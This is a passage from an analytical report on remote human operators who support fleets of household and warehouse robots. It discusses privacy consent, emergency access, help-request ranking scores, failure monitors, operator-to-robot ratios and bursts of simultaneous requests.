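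Limits do less harm if only a few households set them and their preferred operators can also help everyone else. Those households still wait longer when their preferred operators are busy. A company could show them the expected wait when they choose the setting, or let them accept a wider group of operators after two minutes.

### Leaks, break-ins and the law

Home robots have already exposed people to strangers. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that workers who labelled pictures from test versions of a Roomba vacuum had posted some in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. In 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. Corbett (2026) warns in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* that hackers may be able to reach the data vacuums gather.

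An approval button would not have prevented either incident. The Roomba pictures leaked from stored data, and the hackers got in without permission. McGee adds that outsiders can also use subpoenas and search warrants to get data that an owner thought was private. Limits on storage therefore matter as much as limits on live sessions. A company can't leak or hand over video that it didn't keep, but it also can't use that video to train its robots or check what an operator did.

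Privacy law varies by place. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for handling data about identifiable people. Consent is one such basis, and people may withdraw it at any time. The United Kingdom has almost the same rules. TechRadar reports that only 20 US states had data-privacy laws by April 2025, and that Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric data. McGee advises developers who work across borders to follow the strictest law that applies.

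One householder's tap on a phone may not count as consent for everyone else. A partner, lodger or visiting friend may appear in the video without having agreed to it. American rules for home-care providers treat consent in more detail, though they don't cover consumer robots. Under guidance from the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services, consent should state where all the cameras are, why they record, who has access and how long the provider keeps the recordings. Nebraska's health department (DHHS) bans cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, and requires the person receiving care, their planning team and a rights committee to approve cameras in shared rooms.

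A robot maker could meet most of Kentucky's list with a clear page in its app. The maker could not give a fixed location for the camera, because the robot carries it from room to room. The nearest equivalent would be a map of the rooms the robot may enter, marked to show which parts operators may see.

### Emergencies without approval

The main argument against residents' control is that the person who has to approve a session may be the one who needs help. Someone who has fallen in the shower may not be able to reach a phone, and the bathroom is likely to be a no-go zone. If a robot finds them, strict rules would stop it from showing an operator what has happened. Similarly, if there is smoke in an empty house, the owner may be on a plane and unable to approve a session.

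Supporters of residents' control can reply that an operator is too slow to help in the fastest accidents, which the robot has to prevent by itself whether or not anybody approves a call. Immediate access matters mainly for dangers that last from tens of seconds to hours, such as a fall, a fire or a burst pipe. In many of these cases the robot can sound an alarm, speak to the person or call a relative without sending any video.

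In some cases an operator could help but nobody is able to give permission. The GDPR partly allows for these cases, since it lets companies handle personal data without consent when this is necessary to protect someone's vital interests. Residents could give permission in advance for a short list of emergencies. If the robot detected one, it would ask aloud whether the person was all right and message the owner. After 30 seconds without an answer, it would connect an operator, turn on its light and record who had looked and for how long. Other residents might prefer to name a neighbour or relative who could approve sessions for them.

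Owners can also sometimes operate the robot themselves. 1X says owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality device. An owner at work could look at the smoke alarm or free the robot's arm without showing the room to anyone outside the household. However, most owners will have little practice at steering, and the arrangement fails whenever the owner is busy or hurt.

An emergency exception also returns part of the decision to the robot's software. Suppose the 100 robots each send eight requests a day, and the software misclassifies 1 per cent of ordinary requests as emergencies. If no one answered in time, operators would enter up to eight homes a day without permission. If the fleet met one real emergency a month, there could be up to 240 needless intrusions for each real emergency. A stricter threshold would reduce the intrusions but miss more real emergencies.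 The 30-second delay helps because a resident who is at home and well can refuse the call. Most needless sessions would therefore occur in empty homes, where an operator is less likely to see anyone.

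## Do uncertainty and risk scores pick the right robot?

If two robots are waiting when an operator becomes free, the operator helps the one with the higher score. This is useful only if that robot usually needs help more than the other. A robot heading for a failure won't call for help if its score stays below the threshold, and a robot that would have managed alone may call an operator, which is a false alarm. Even without these mistakes, the order can be wrong because the same score may mean different things for robots doing different chores in different homes.

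### One hundred simulated robots

In 2022 Hoque and colleagues tested ranking rules on simulated fleets of 100 robots. Each fleet had 10 supervisors, which were programs that could already do the tasks well. The three tasks were walking as a humanoid, walking as a four-legged robot, and moving a cube into a goal position with a four-fingered hand. Each fleet began with a policy trained on 5,000 examples, then worked and learned from help for 10,000 steps. The researchers averaged the results of three runs for every combination of rule and task.

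Their own rule puts failed robots first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk. They compared it with ranking by uncertainty, with the combined score (on the hand task only), and with random allocation that used about as much of the supervisors' time. In another comparison, supervisors only reset failed robots, and the policy got extra demonstrations in advance instead of learning from help.

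Fleets under the proposed rule completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three cases. The largest gap in return was the often-quoted 8.8 times. These fleets also needed the fewest hard resets on the two walking tasks, but not on the hand task. Hoque and colleagues suspect the hand task was too difficult for the robots to do alone, so prompt resets just gave them more chances to drop the cube.

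In further tests, removing parts of the rule lowered the number of completed tasks. Setting the minimum teleoperation session to five steps gave a better return than setting it to one, which ended help too soon, or to 20 or more, which prolonged it needlessly.

The fleets in these results were getting help from supervisors. A less quoted test measured what each fleet had learned by freezing the trained policies and running them for another 10,000 steps, during which supervisors reset failed robots but never steered them. The table shows how many tasks the fleets completed.

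| Rule during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Random allocation | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Combined score | – | – | 4,296 |
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| *Supervisor program doing the task itself* | *894* | *293* | *21,609* |

On the hand task, the policy produced by random allocation completed 22 per cent more tasks than the one produced by the proposed rule, and more than twice as many as the one produced by the uncertainty rule. On the humanoid task, the proposed rule beat random allocation by 25, but this is less than the standard deviation between random allocation's own runs (about 40). The uncertainty rule clearly beat random allocation only on the four-legged robot.

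Random allocation may have worked well because it produced examples from every part of the task, whereas allocation by uncertainty keeps sending supervisors to similar odd situations. The test shows that helping the most uncertain robot doesn't always teach the fleet the most, and that the 8.8 figure is a poor measure of how good the trained policies were. It doesn't show that random allocation would get an operator to a slipping glass in time.

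### Four real arms

The researchers then compared four of the rules on real robots, using the four block-pushing arms and two people. They ran three trials of 250 steps for each rule. The proposed rule again did best on completed tasks, resets, idle time and return on human effort, but only by a small margin.

Hoque and colleagues give two likely reasons. In simulation, the risk critic received exact readings of the robot's state, but on the real arms it had to learn from camera pictures, which is harder. The uncertainty score also suited the simulated supervisors better than people. The simulated supervisors were programs that always did the same thing in the same situation, whereas a person may push a block either way round when both are equally good. The policy then looks uncertain where it needs no help.

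### When several actions are equally good

If half of the demonstrations move the gripper to the left of a jug and half to the right, copies of a policy trained on them may output opposite movements. The variance between the copies is then high, so the robot calls an operator, even though either movement would have worked. Worse, a policy that averages the two movements may drive the gripper into the jug.

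Datta and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a policy that gives every possible action a number called its energy. Lower energy means a better match with the demonstrations, and more than one action can have low energy. To measure uncertainty, they train two copies and compare all the probabilities that the copies give to the actions, rather than one proposed action from each. The measure, called Jeffreys divergence, is:

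*D* = mean₁(*E*₂ − *E*₁) + mean₂(*E*₁ − *E*₂)

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the energies that the two copies give to an action. Mean₁ is the average over actions drawn from the first copy, and mean₂ is the average over actions drawn from the second. If both copies give left and right a 50 per cent chance each, *D* is 0, even though two actions drawn at random would differ half the time. If one copy gives left a 90 per cent chance and the other gives right a 90 per cent chance, *D* is about 3.5. The robot then calls for help because the copies have learned different things, not because there are two good routes.

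In their main simulation, 100 robot arms stacked cubes with help from ten simulated supervisors, who grasped cubes in four different ways. The fleet completed 26.7 stacks on average, compared with 7.0 for a fleet that used an ordinary policy and ranked robots by variance. When the researchers kept the new policy but allocated help at random, the fleet completed none. The policies did not learn during this test, and the reported returns imply that supervisors spent equal time helping in each case. The test is therefore good evidence that a score can direct help to the right robots, although 27 stacks from 100 robots in 10,000 steps is very few.

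The real-world test used four arms and the two people who pushed blocks around an obstacle in opposite directions. Over 150 steps, the new method averaged 36.3 successes, compared with 7.0 for the older one, and its return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13. Much of this gain came from the policy rather than the ranking, since the energy-based policy had 20.3 successes without steering help. Steering help did not reduce accidents, as the arms needed 37.0 hard resets with it and 35.3 without it.

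The new score takes about 340 times as long to compute as variance, but still less than a second for 100 robots. Using five copies instead of two raised the score's correlation with the gap between the robot's action and an expert's from 0.69 to 0.80, and multiplied the computing time by 2.6.

Diffusion policies can also represent several good actions, because they start from a random movement and correct it in several passes until it resembles a demonstrated one. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (2025) builds a score from those corrections, using both how much they differ between alternative movements and how much they vary within each. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) instead uses the policy's training loss, which is high when the policy is bad at recovering a movement from a noisy version of it. Both methods are for a single robot.

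In 2026, Shen tested ranking by this loss on a simulated fleet doing the same hand task as in the 2022 experiments. Shen adjusted the threshold according to the outcomes, which kept the number of requests closer to the amount of supervision available. The fleet completed a larger share of its attempts than a fleet using the original benchmark's ordinary network. Both the policy and the score were new, so this comparison can't show how much the ranking contributed.

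### Confident errors

A robot may close its gripper a centimetre short of a jug's handle, lift nothing, and carry on as if it held the jug. If all the copies of its policy make the same mistake, their disagreement is low and the robot doesn't call anyone.

*OGAM* (2026) shows that such errors are hard to detect even with a good monitor. Its monitor tracks which objects in the camera picture a policy attends to. The paper tests it on four vision-language-action policies, which turn pictures and a written instruction into movements. Rewording the instructions cut the policies' success rates from 100 per cent to between 48 and 92 per cent. The monitor stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failing runs and only 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones. In most of the failures it did not catch, the policy was attending to the right object but the gripper missed it.

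Detecting these failures requires checking whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel with two parts. One looks for erratic changes in the policy's planned actions, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot keeps doing things that don't solve the task. Calling for help whenever either part raises an alarm can increase false alarms, according to the same work.

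*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's situation with stored records of successful runs. Five times a second, the software finds similar moments in those runs and checks whether the robot's planned movements resemble what happened next. After two failed checks in a row, it hands control to the operator. The software also tracks how far the task should have progressed, so a robot that repeats a failed grasp eventually runs out of matching moments. In ten runs where the object was lower than it looked, the software caught every failure with this tracking and 30 per cent without it.

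The tests used one two-armed robot doing jobs such as folding towels and packing boxes. After two rounds of help and retraining, its average success rate over seven tasks rose from 30.9 to 80.0 per cent. The rate reached 68.6 per cent when a person decided when to take over and hand back control. The automatic version also took less of the operator's time, 122.9 seconds per task instead of 179.9.

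A separate test measured missed requests and false alarms. The researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres in ten runs, so that the robot's grasp failed, and left the box in place in ten others.

| Method | Failures caught | Undisturbed runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger, based on disagreement with the operator | 40% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, based on novelty | 80% | 90% |

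AutoIntervene's results are impressive, but they cover one disturbance in one task, and the researchers adapted the two older methods to their robot themselves. With no false alarms in ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test used only one robot, so it couldn't show whether the scores would rank several robots correctly.

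### Scores that drift

When a company retrains its fleet's policy, a score that worked for the old policy may not work for the new one. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, using 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. They applied a failure monitor trained on one task to another task, for which the arm used a different version of its policy.

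The measure is the chance that a failing run gets a higher score than a successful run of the same task. A perfect monitor would get 1, and a coin toss would get 0.5. The monitor averaged 0.62 before the switch and 0.536 after it, which is little better than chance. Its result didn't drop for one of the four policies, but it was only 0.58 for that policy before the switch.

A company can't solve this by moving the threshold, because a lower threshold makes more robots call but leaves them in the same order. Jadhav and colleagues instead adjust the last layer of the monitor's network after every run, according to whether the run succeeded. This raised the average after a switch to 0.656. The adjusted monitor did no better than the fixed one in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 it reached 0.71 against 0.51. On the original task, before any switch, the adjusted monitor did worse, scoring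 0.56 against the fixed one's 0.62.

A large fleet could collect 30 outcomes within minutes, while a single robot might need a day. But somebody or something has to record whether each chore succeeded, and if an operator rescues a robot, the company never finds out whether it would have failed without help. Some systems, such as Sirius-Fleet, therefore retrain their failure predictors on the rescues, in rounds between deployments.

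The operator's first movements can also show whether a robot called at the right time. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowers the threshold for calling if the operator begins by undoing what the robot just did, because the call probably came too late. It raises the threshold if the robot would have made the same movements as the operator, because the call probably came too early. In most of the settings tested, robots that learned from help timed this way did better than those using other methods with the same amount of expert help. In a fleet, the software would have to allow for time spent in the queue. If a robot keeps moving while it waits, the operator may have to undo its movements even though it called on time.

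### What false alarms cost a fleet

Serious trouble is rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce many unnecessary requests. Suppose the 100 home robots attempt 1,000 short tasks an hour, and 60 of these would fail without help. A score that catches 90 per cent of the failures produces 54 useful requests and misses six. If it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 940 tasks, it adds 47 requests. The total is about 100 an hour, as in the earlier examples, but nearly half are unnecessary.

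False-alarm rates can be much higher in new situations. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set one simulated monitor to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but it raised them in 26.5 per cent on tasks it had not seen before. In the home fleet, that rate would produce about 200 more false alarms an hour. Even if an operator could dismiss each one in a minute, the extra alarms would raise the load from 5 to 8.4, and the company would need at least nine operators to keep up.

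Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out when acting on an alarm is worthwhile. They assumed that every alarm stops the robot and starts the task again, and that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. For one policy, a simple monitor caught 88 per cent of failing runs, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 of a reset, while each false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, including the repeated attempt. There were 6.3 successful runs for every failure, so the highest false-alarm rate that would pay for itself was:

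(0.88 × 0.09) / (6.3 × 1.24) ≈ 1 per cent

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent. Even for a detector that stopped every failing run at the start, the highest acceptable rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent across the two main policies tested. These limits are low because a reset is so wasteful. A remote operator who glances at a video and lets the robot continue wastes much less, so a home fleet could tolerate more false alarms, as long as the robot can wait safely and the queue is short.

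An accurate alarm may also come too late for help to work. In one study, researchers restarted simulated runs from saved moments more than 128,000 times to see what could still have rescued them. Of 66 failed runs of one policy, only 14 had any moment from which the policy had a good chance of finishing by itself. With a recovery script that allowed the robot to pause, let go and back away before trying again, the number rose to 34. But with a deliberately weakened policy, the same script reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87. Whether a robot is worth helping therefore depends on what the helper can do. A skilled operator might rescue runs that this script could not, but the study did not test this.

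### Asking when help will be useful

The alert system that Jiang and colleagues built for exploring robots estimates how useful an operator's help will be. It learned from 134 simulated missions how much reward to expect from calling an operator and from carrying on alone, and it calls when calling has the higher expected reward. The network also learns to predict how well the robot will progress by itself and how well it will progress after an operator helps.

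Twenty people then each supervised one real four-legged robot on three ten-minute missions, while also checking pictures of objects it had found. The robot explored an average of 678 square metres with the learned alerts, 596 with the simple rule that raises an alert when the robot stops making progress, and 569 with no alerts. The learned system raised 10.7 alerts per mission, compared with 17.0 under the simple rule, and 63 per cent of its alerts led to help that got the robot exploring again, compared with 47 per cent. People also reported a lower workload. The robot recovered slightly faster after an alert, but the difference was not statistically significant.

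A prediction like this would suit a queue well, because operators could go first to the robots that gain most from help, much as they do under the Whittle index. But each person in the study had only one robot, and Jiang and colleagues leave robots competing for an operator to future work. The study also measured success by the area explored. A home robot could make good progress with the dishes while carrying a knife past a child, so its score would need to include harm as well as progress.

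### Putting different robots on one scale

To order a queue, software has to compare robots in different situations, and it can't do this reliably with raw uncertainty. Suppose copies of the policy disagree by 2 centimetres about how far one robot should sweep a broom, and by half a centimetre about where another should set down a glass. The variance for the broom is 16 times as large, so that robot gets help first, although only the glass is likely to break. Rescaling all the scores by the fleet's average wouldn't change the robots' order.

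A company could instead turn each score into the probability of a particular failure within, say, the next minute. It would check against its records that robots given a 20 per cent chance of failing do fail about one time in five, for each kind of chore and in both dim and bright kitchens. It could then weight that probability by the harm the failure would do and by how much of that harm an operator could prevent. The tests by Jadhav and colleagues compare only runs of the same task, so even a monitor that did perfectly on them might rank the robot with the broom ahead of the one with the glass.

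The estimate also has to extend further into the future than the wait for an operator, which exceeds 30 seconds for half of all robots in the six-operator example. An urgent robot waits much longer if the software mislabels it, so a company needs to know how often its scores fail to identify urgent robots.

The company can't learn this from the queue, because robots with low scores never join it. Operators could check a random sample of robots that haven't called for help, where residents allow it. If operators found a robot in trouble in two out of 200 checks, about one robot in the fleet of 100 would typically be in trouble without anyone knowing. The company would have to repeat the sampling after every change to the policy.

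Finally, the score should do better than random order and first come, first served with the same amount of operator time. The comparisons on real fleets by Hoque, Datta and their colleagues used only four robot arms. Until a company has run such a comparison on its own robots, it should use scores to rank only robots that have already stopped safely, where a wrong choice wastes time but doesn't injure anyone.

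## How many robots can one person look after?

Published operator ratios range from six robots per person in one laboratory to 50 in a chain of shops. Much of this spread comes from differences in the robots, the help they need and how each organisation counts its staff, so a high ratio is weak evidence that a system works well.

### What a ratio depends on

If a company wants its operators to be busy for at most a share *b* of their time, each operator can serve roughly this many robots:

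robots per operator = *b* × 60 / (requests per robot per hour × service time in minutes)

With a limit of 70 per cent, the formula gives very different answers for different fleets:

| Requests per robot per hour | Service time | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes (the home fleet) | 14 |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 252 |
| 30 | 6 seconds | 14 |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 1.4 |

Two of these fleets have a ratio of 14, but their robots would wait for different lengths of time. In the Erlang model, with a load of 5 and six operators, the mean wait is 106 seconds if each request takes three minutes. If each takes six seconds, the mean wait is 3.5 seconds, because a busy operator becomes free much sooner. But those operators have to judge a new scene about every seven seconds.

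The number of robots one person can look after depends on the kind of help they need, because clicking on a parcel takes less time than steering an arm around a saucepan. In some systems, a person commands a whole group instead of helping one robot at a time. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated 80 robots with one operator, who added and cancelled tasks, changed priorities and moved robots between teams. Software worked out what each robot should do. The operator gave about eight commands in three minutes. The paper's comparisons measure how well the software plans, not the operator's workload or mistakes, so they don't show that one person could rescue 80 stuck robots.

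Ratios also depend on which people the company counts. Covering one operator's post day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. A company with 20 robots per operator on duty therefore has fewer than five robots per operator employed, and it can truthfully publish either figure. Many companies don't count the on-site workers who pick up fallen robots.

### Two people and twelve robots

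In the HELP system, Zhai and colleagues divide the work on twelve robots between a teleoperator, who only steers, and a floor operator, who triggers takeovers and resets the scene after each attempt. That is six robots per person, or twelve counting only the teleoperator.

The researchers separated the roles because people lose time and concentration when they switch between steering and resetting. Walking from robot to robot would also waste a skilled teleoperator's time. The floor operator sees all twelve robots and can set up situations where the policy tends to fail, so that the teleoperator can demonstrate how to recover.

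The robots practised four laboratory chores. They put a beaker in a refrigerator, loaded a plate into a measuring instrument, moved four filled test tubes between racks, and dropped a magnetic bar into a beaker before placing the beaker on a stirrer. Each chore had a time limit of 60 to 200 seconds. A robot failed the refrigerator chore, for example, if it dropped the beaker or spilled any liquid, even if it recovered afterwards.

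After each round of work, the researchers retrained the policy on the teleoperator's rescues and on parts of the robots' own runs. A separate model divided each run into stretches where the robot made progress, idled, caused a failure or recovered, and the researchers kept only the progress and the recoveries. They retrained the policy once for the stirrer chore and twice for the others.

| Chore | Success before | Success after | Success if the last round used rescues alone | Tasks per hour, before and after |
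|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 60% | 10 → 42 |
| Measuring instrument | 30% | 90% | 60% | 13 → 42 |
| Test tubes | 35% | 95% | 70% | 14 → 37 |
| Stirrer | 55% | 90% | 70% | 66 → 112 |

The robots improved a great deal, but the teleoperator had to do a lot of work. For the refrigerator chore, the researchers trained on 201 rescues in the first round and 242 in the second. Training on rescues alone raised the success rate in every comparison. Adding selected parts of the robots' own runs required no more rescues. Averaged over seven comparisons, it slightly more than doubled the gain in both success rate and tasks per hour. But the policies trained on both also had more data, so it's unclear how much of the extra gain came from careful selection and how much from having more examples.

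The success rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 attempts per policy. If there were 20, the true rate for the refrigerator could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.

The hourly figures describe a single robot that never waits for anyone. The final refrigerator policy took 67 seconds per attempt, so about 54 attempts fit into an hour. At 80 per cent success, that makes 43 completed tasks, close to the reported 42. But if twelve robots did this chore without a pause, one of them would need the floor operator about every six seconds. If the operator took 30 seconds to reset each scene, each robot would get a turn every six minutes and work for only 67 seconds of that time. A robot in a home would wait less, because nobody has to undo a chore that went well.

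Every run used the same two people and twelve robots, including the runs in which the researchers trained only on rescues. The results therefore can't show whether two people could manage 20 robots or would have done better with eight.

### From one to fifty people for 100 robots

Hoque and colleagues varied the number of people only in simulation, where they ran their proposed ranking rule on fleets of 100 robots with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors.

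On the two walking tasks, robots fell faster than a single supervisor could reset them, so many lay idle. Each reset took five steps, so one supervisor could do at most 2,000 in a run of 10,000 steps. In a separate test with ten supervisors who did nothing but resets, the humanoid robots fell about 11,900 times, enough to keep six supervisors busy throughout. With too few supervisors, robots can also keep falling because a supervisor who is always resetting them has no time to demonstrate how to avoid the next fall.

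Fleets with more supervisors completed more tasks, but each addition helped less than the one before, and fleets with 25 supervisors did about as well as those with 50. In the robot-hand task, having more than five supervisors made little visible difference.

Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort on the walking tasks, even though larger groups completed more tasks. Because the formula for the return multiplies by the number of supervisors, 25 supervisors would have had a return at least 2.5 times as high as ten did if both groups had spent the same total time helping. Their return was lower, so they must have spent more than 2.5 times as long. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the larger groups gave help the robots didn't need. This probably happened because a rule sends idle supervisors to any robot with a score above zero.

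The researchers also varied the length of a hard reset from 1 to 500 steps. With longer resets, the fleet completed fewer tasks and its robots spent more time idle, yet the number of resets fell. When each reset took 500 steps, ten supervisors could do at most 200 in the whole run. A company that sends technicians to people's homes should therefore be careful when interpreting a low number of resets, which may only mean that fallen robots are still waiting for one.

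The most efficient number of operators can be smaller than the safest. Suppose an operator for the 100 home robots costs $20 an hour and an hour of a robot's work is worth $30. In the Erlang model, a seventh operator saves the robots about 128 minutes of waiting every hour, worth $64. An eighth saves only 32 minutes, worth $16, so a company that counted only lost work would stop at seven.

But the eighth operator also cuts the number of robots that wait more than 30 seconds from 23 an hour to 10. The eighth operator is worth the money if these long waits each do more than about 31 cents' worth of damage on average. The return on human effort in the simulations did not include such damage.

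Even if its robots failed at the same rate, a company that copied the ratio of ten robots per person would get less help from each operator than the simulated supervisors gave, because people get tired and the simulated supervisors did not.

### Warehouses, shops and driverless taxis

Plus One Robotics supplies robot arms that pick parcels and small items in warehouses, and calls its remote operators crew chiefs. When an arm's confidence in its next pick is too low, it sends a picture to a crew chief, who indicates which parcel to take or clicks "Empty" if nothing is left. In the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an operator says they can control 20 or more robots at once.

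Crew chiefs give remote advice, usually in about six seconds, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. A crew chief who is busy 70 per cent of the time could therefore answer about seven requests a minute, which would let each of 20 arms call about once every three minutes. Nieves of Plus One told the magazine that these interventions could hardly get shorter, so the company would have to halve the requests per arm to give each crew chief 40 arms at the same workload.

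The figure of 20 comes from the company's own blog, so it is safer to read it as what an operator can manage than as a typical workload. It also leaves out the warehouse staff who deal with broken robot arms. Nieves says a stopped robot is usually confused rather than broken, which helps explain why such a high ratio is possible. Hoque and colleagues give no ratio for Amazon and Nimble, whose warehouse robots also get help from remote people.

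The Tokyo company Telexistence makes robot arms that restock drinks in convenience-store refrigerators. When an arm drops a can, an operator in Manila puts on a virtual-reality headset and steers the arm. Each operator can monitor up to 50 robots, according to RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025).

The number of staff suggests a lower ratio in practice. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* describes around 60 people who monitor robots day and night in more than 300 stores. If each store has one robot and all 60 people work at once, each person looks after about five robots. If the 60 are the whole workforce and each works 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any time, and each looks after about 21 robots.

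It is also unclear how often the shop robots need help. RoboHorizon reports that the software fails in about 4 per cent of cases, whereas Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that problems occur about 4 per cent of the time. One person could not look after 50 working robots if each needed steering 4 per cent of the time, because together they would keep two people fully busy.

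One person might manage 50 robots if the 4 per cent refers to drinks. If each robot shelves 1,000 drinks a day and fails with 40 of them, the 50 robots would produce 2,000 failures a day, leaving the person on duty at most 43 seconds for each. The South China Morning Post reports that each robot replaces only one to three hours of human work per store, so the robots may also stand idle for much of the day.

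A shop robot that has dropped a can in a back room can usually wait without endangering anyone. Remote staff can also fix many of its failures without help from the shop's employees, as The Robot Report describes. A home robot that has fallen across a doorway can't safely be left there, and remote staff can't fix the problem without help from someone in the home.

Wages affect the ratio too. The Manila operators earn $250 to $315 a month, so covering one post day and night costs at most about $1,320 a month in pay. That is $66 per robot if each operator on duty watches 20 robots, and $26 if each watches 50. Telexistence would save only $40 per robot each month by moving from 20 to 50. A company that hired its operators in San Francisco would have a much stronger reason to assign more robots to each operator.

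Waymo's February 2026 figures of about 70 agents for 3,000 cars give the often-quoted ratio of 43 cars per agent. The agents include the response team that deals with collisions and emergency crews, but not the people who go out to stranded cars, and the cars include parked ones. Waymo also reported that its cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If they averaged 15 to 20 miles an hour, between 1,200 and 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. The ratio would be higher at rush hour unless more agents worked then.

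Waymo does not say how many requests the agents answer or how long each takes, but its other figures put an upper limit on the time agents could have spent per ride. With 400,000 rides a week, there were about 34 rides for every hour an agent was on duty. Even if the agents were always busy, they could have spent an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride.

The true amount of help could be far smaller. Hampshire and colleagues assumed one ten-minute request every 11,000 miles, and at that rate the whole Waymo fleet would take up less than half of one agent's time. Either Waymo's cars request help much more often, or most of its agents are waiting for calls at any given time. The ratio of 43 is consistent with both possibilities, so another company can't use it to decide how many people to hire. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously, so they are free to handle other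 requests.

### How much attention a person has

How many robots one person can look after also depends on how well that person chooses between them. Hoque and colleagues describe *Scaled Autonomy* by Swamy and colleagues (2020) as the closest earlier work to Fleet-DAgger. In that study, one person first supervised four robots while software learned a model of that person's preferences. The software then used the model to help the person supervise twelve.

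This method learns priorities from the operator's choices, so nobody has to write them down. If an operator watching four kitchens always helps the robot with the glass before the robot at the closed door, the software learns to rank the one with the glass higher. It also learns the operator's oversights. If the operator never notices robots that block a wheelchair user's way, the software will probably rank them low too.

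A model of preferences also saves only the time spent choosing. Suppose each robot needs ten minutes of help an hour. Four robots would take up 40 minutes of the operator's time each hour, but twelve would need two hours of help every hour, however well the software chose. The home robots each needed only three minutes an hour. At that rate, twelve would take up 36 minutes, and help with choosing could make twelve manageable.

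Their review of earlier research mentions two other ways to help one operator handle more robots. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) put a software adviser between the robots and the operator to filter the requests. Zheng and colleagues (2013) estimated how long each moving robot had before it would stop, and used those estimates to direct the operator to robots. The second method could suit a home fleet, since the household loses no time if the operator answers a question before the robot stops.

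Experiments with people give much lower numbers of robots per person than the companies do. In the maze study by Crandall and Cummings, people did best with four to six robots, but they had to notice problems themselves and give every robot frequent instructions. Those sessions lasted eight minutes, and the missions in the alert study by Jiang and colleagues lasted ten minutes, so neither study can show how people perform after hours of work.

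An operator who is busy for 70 per cent of an eight-hour shift would handle about 112 three-minute requests or 3,360 six-second ones. An operator handling the long requests has to steer carefully for hours, while one handling the short requests has to keep making quick decisions without clicking on the usual answer out of habit. The same limit on busy time may therefore be too high for one job and needlessly low for the other.

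Tired or hurried operators may also give worse help. Suppose operators cut the time per request from three minutes to two and a half, but one call in four has to be repeated because the help didn't solve the problem. Each problem then takes about 3.3 minutes (2.5 / 0.75), and the load rises from 5 to about 5.6. In this example, hurrying saves time only if fewer than one call in six has to be repeated.

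Poor help can also affect later work if the fleet trains on it. Zhai and colleagues describe how a good teleoperator slows down before inserting a test tube and lifts the gripper higher to clear the rack. An operator with several robots waiting may skip both steps and still get the tube in. The policy would then learn the riskier movement from a rescue that counted as a success. HELP's results measure the robots' success, speed and progress before failure, so they don't show whether the teleoperator's movements got worse during a long session.

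A company whose robots stop safely while they wait for help can find its own limit by varying the number of robots per operator. The 100 home robots could have six operators on some days and eight on others, with the same people working under both arrangements. The company would record waiting times, service times and repeated calls, and check a sample of the answers. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 1 to 2 per cent, it would need to check the answers to about 2,300 requests under each arrangement, which the fleet produces in 23 hours of work. Detecting the same rise in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift would take about four times as long, because only a quarter of the requests arrive then.

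## What happens when many robots ask at once?

The Erlang formula assumes that robots call for help independently. If that were true of the 100 home robots, ten or more would call in the same minute about once in 100,000 minutes, and 40 would practically never call at once. Real fleets get such bursts far more often because many robots can run into trouble for the same reason.

### Why requests come together

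All the robots in a fleet run the same policy, so they share its weaknesses. If the training data contains few Christmas trees, half the fleet may start hesitating in the same week of December. A faulty software update can give every robot a new weakness at once. Driverless cars also share software, so a fault in a few of them is a reason to restrict them all. In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States after California banned them from freeways in the state, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

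Outside events can also affect many robots at once. A power cut darkens every home in a district, and a network fault can disconnect all the robots on that network.

A busy hour has a similar effect but builds up more slowly. Suppose eight operators serve the 100 home robots, and between 6 and 7 p.m. each robot needs help twice per hour of work instead of once. Requests then arrive faster than the operators can handle them. By the end of the hour, about ten robots are waiting, and a robot that asks for help at that point waits about four minutes instead of the usual 10 seconds. A company can predict its busy hours and schedule more operators for them, but it usually gets no warning of a power cut.

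### Forty robots and eight operators

Suppose 40 of the 100 robots call at the same moment, all eight operators are free, and each request takes exactly three minutes. Eight robots get help immediately. Each later group of eight waits three minutes longer than the group before it, so the last group waits 12 minutes. The mean wait is six minutes, 36 times as long as on a normal day.

If *n* robots call together, *c* operators share the work and each request takes *s* minutes, the waits are:

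longest wait = (*n* / *c* − 1) × *s*

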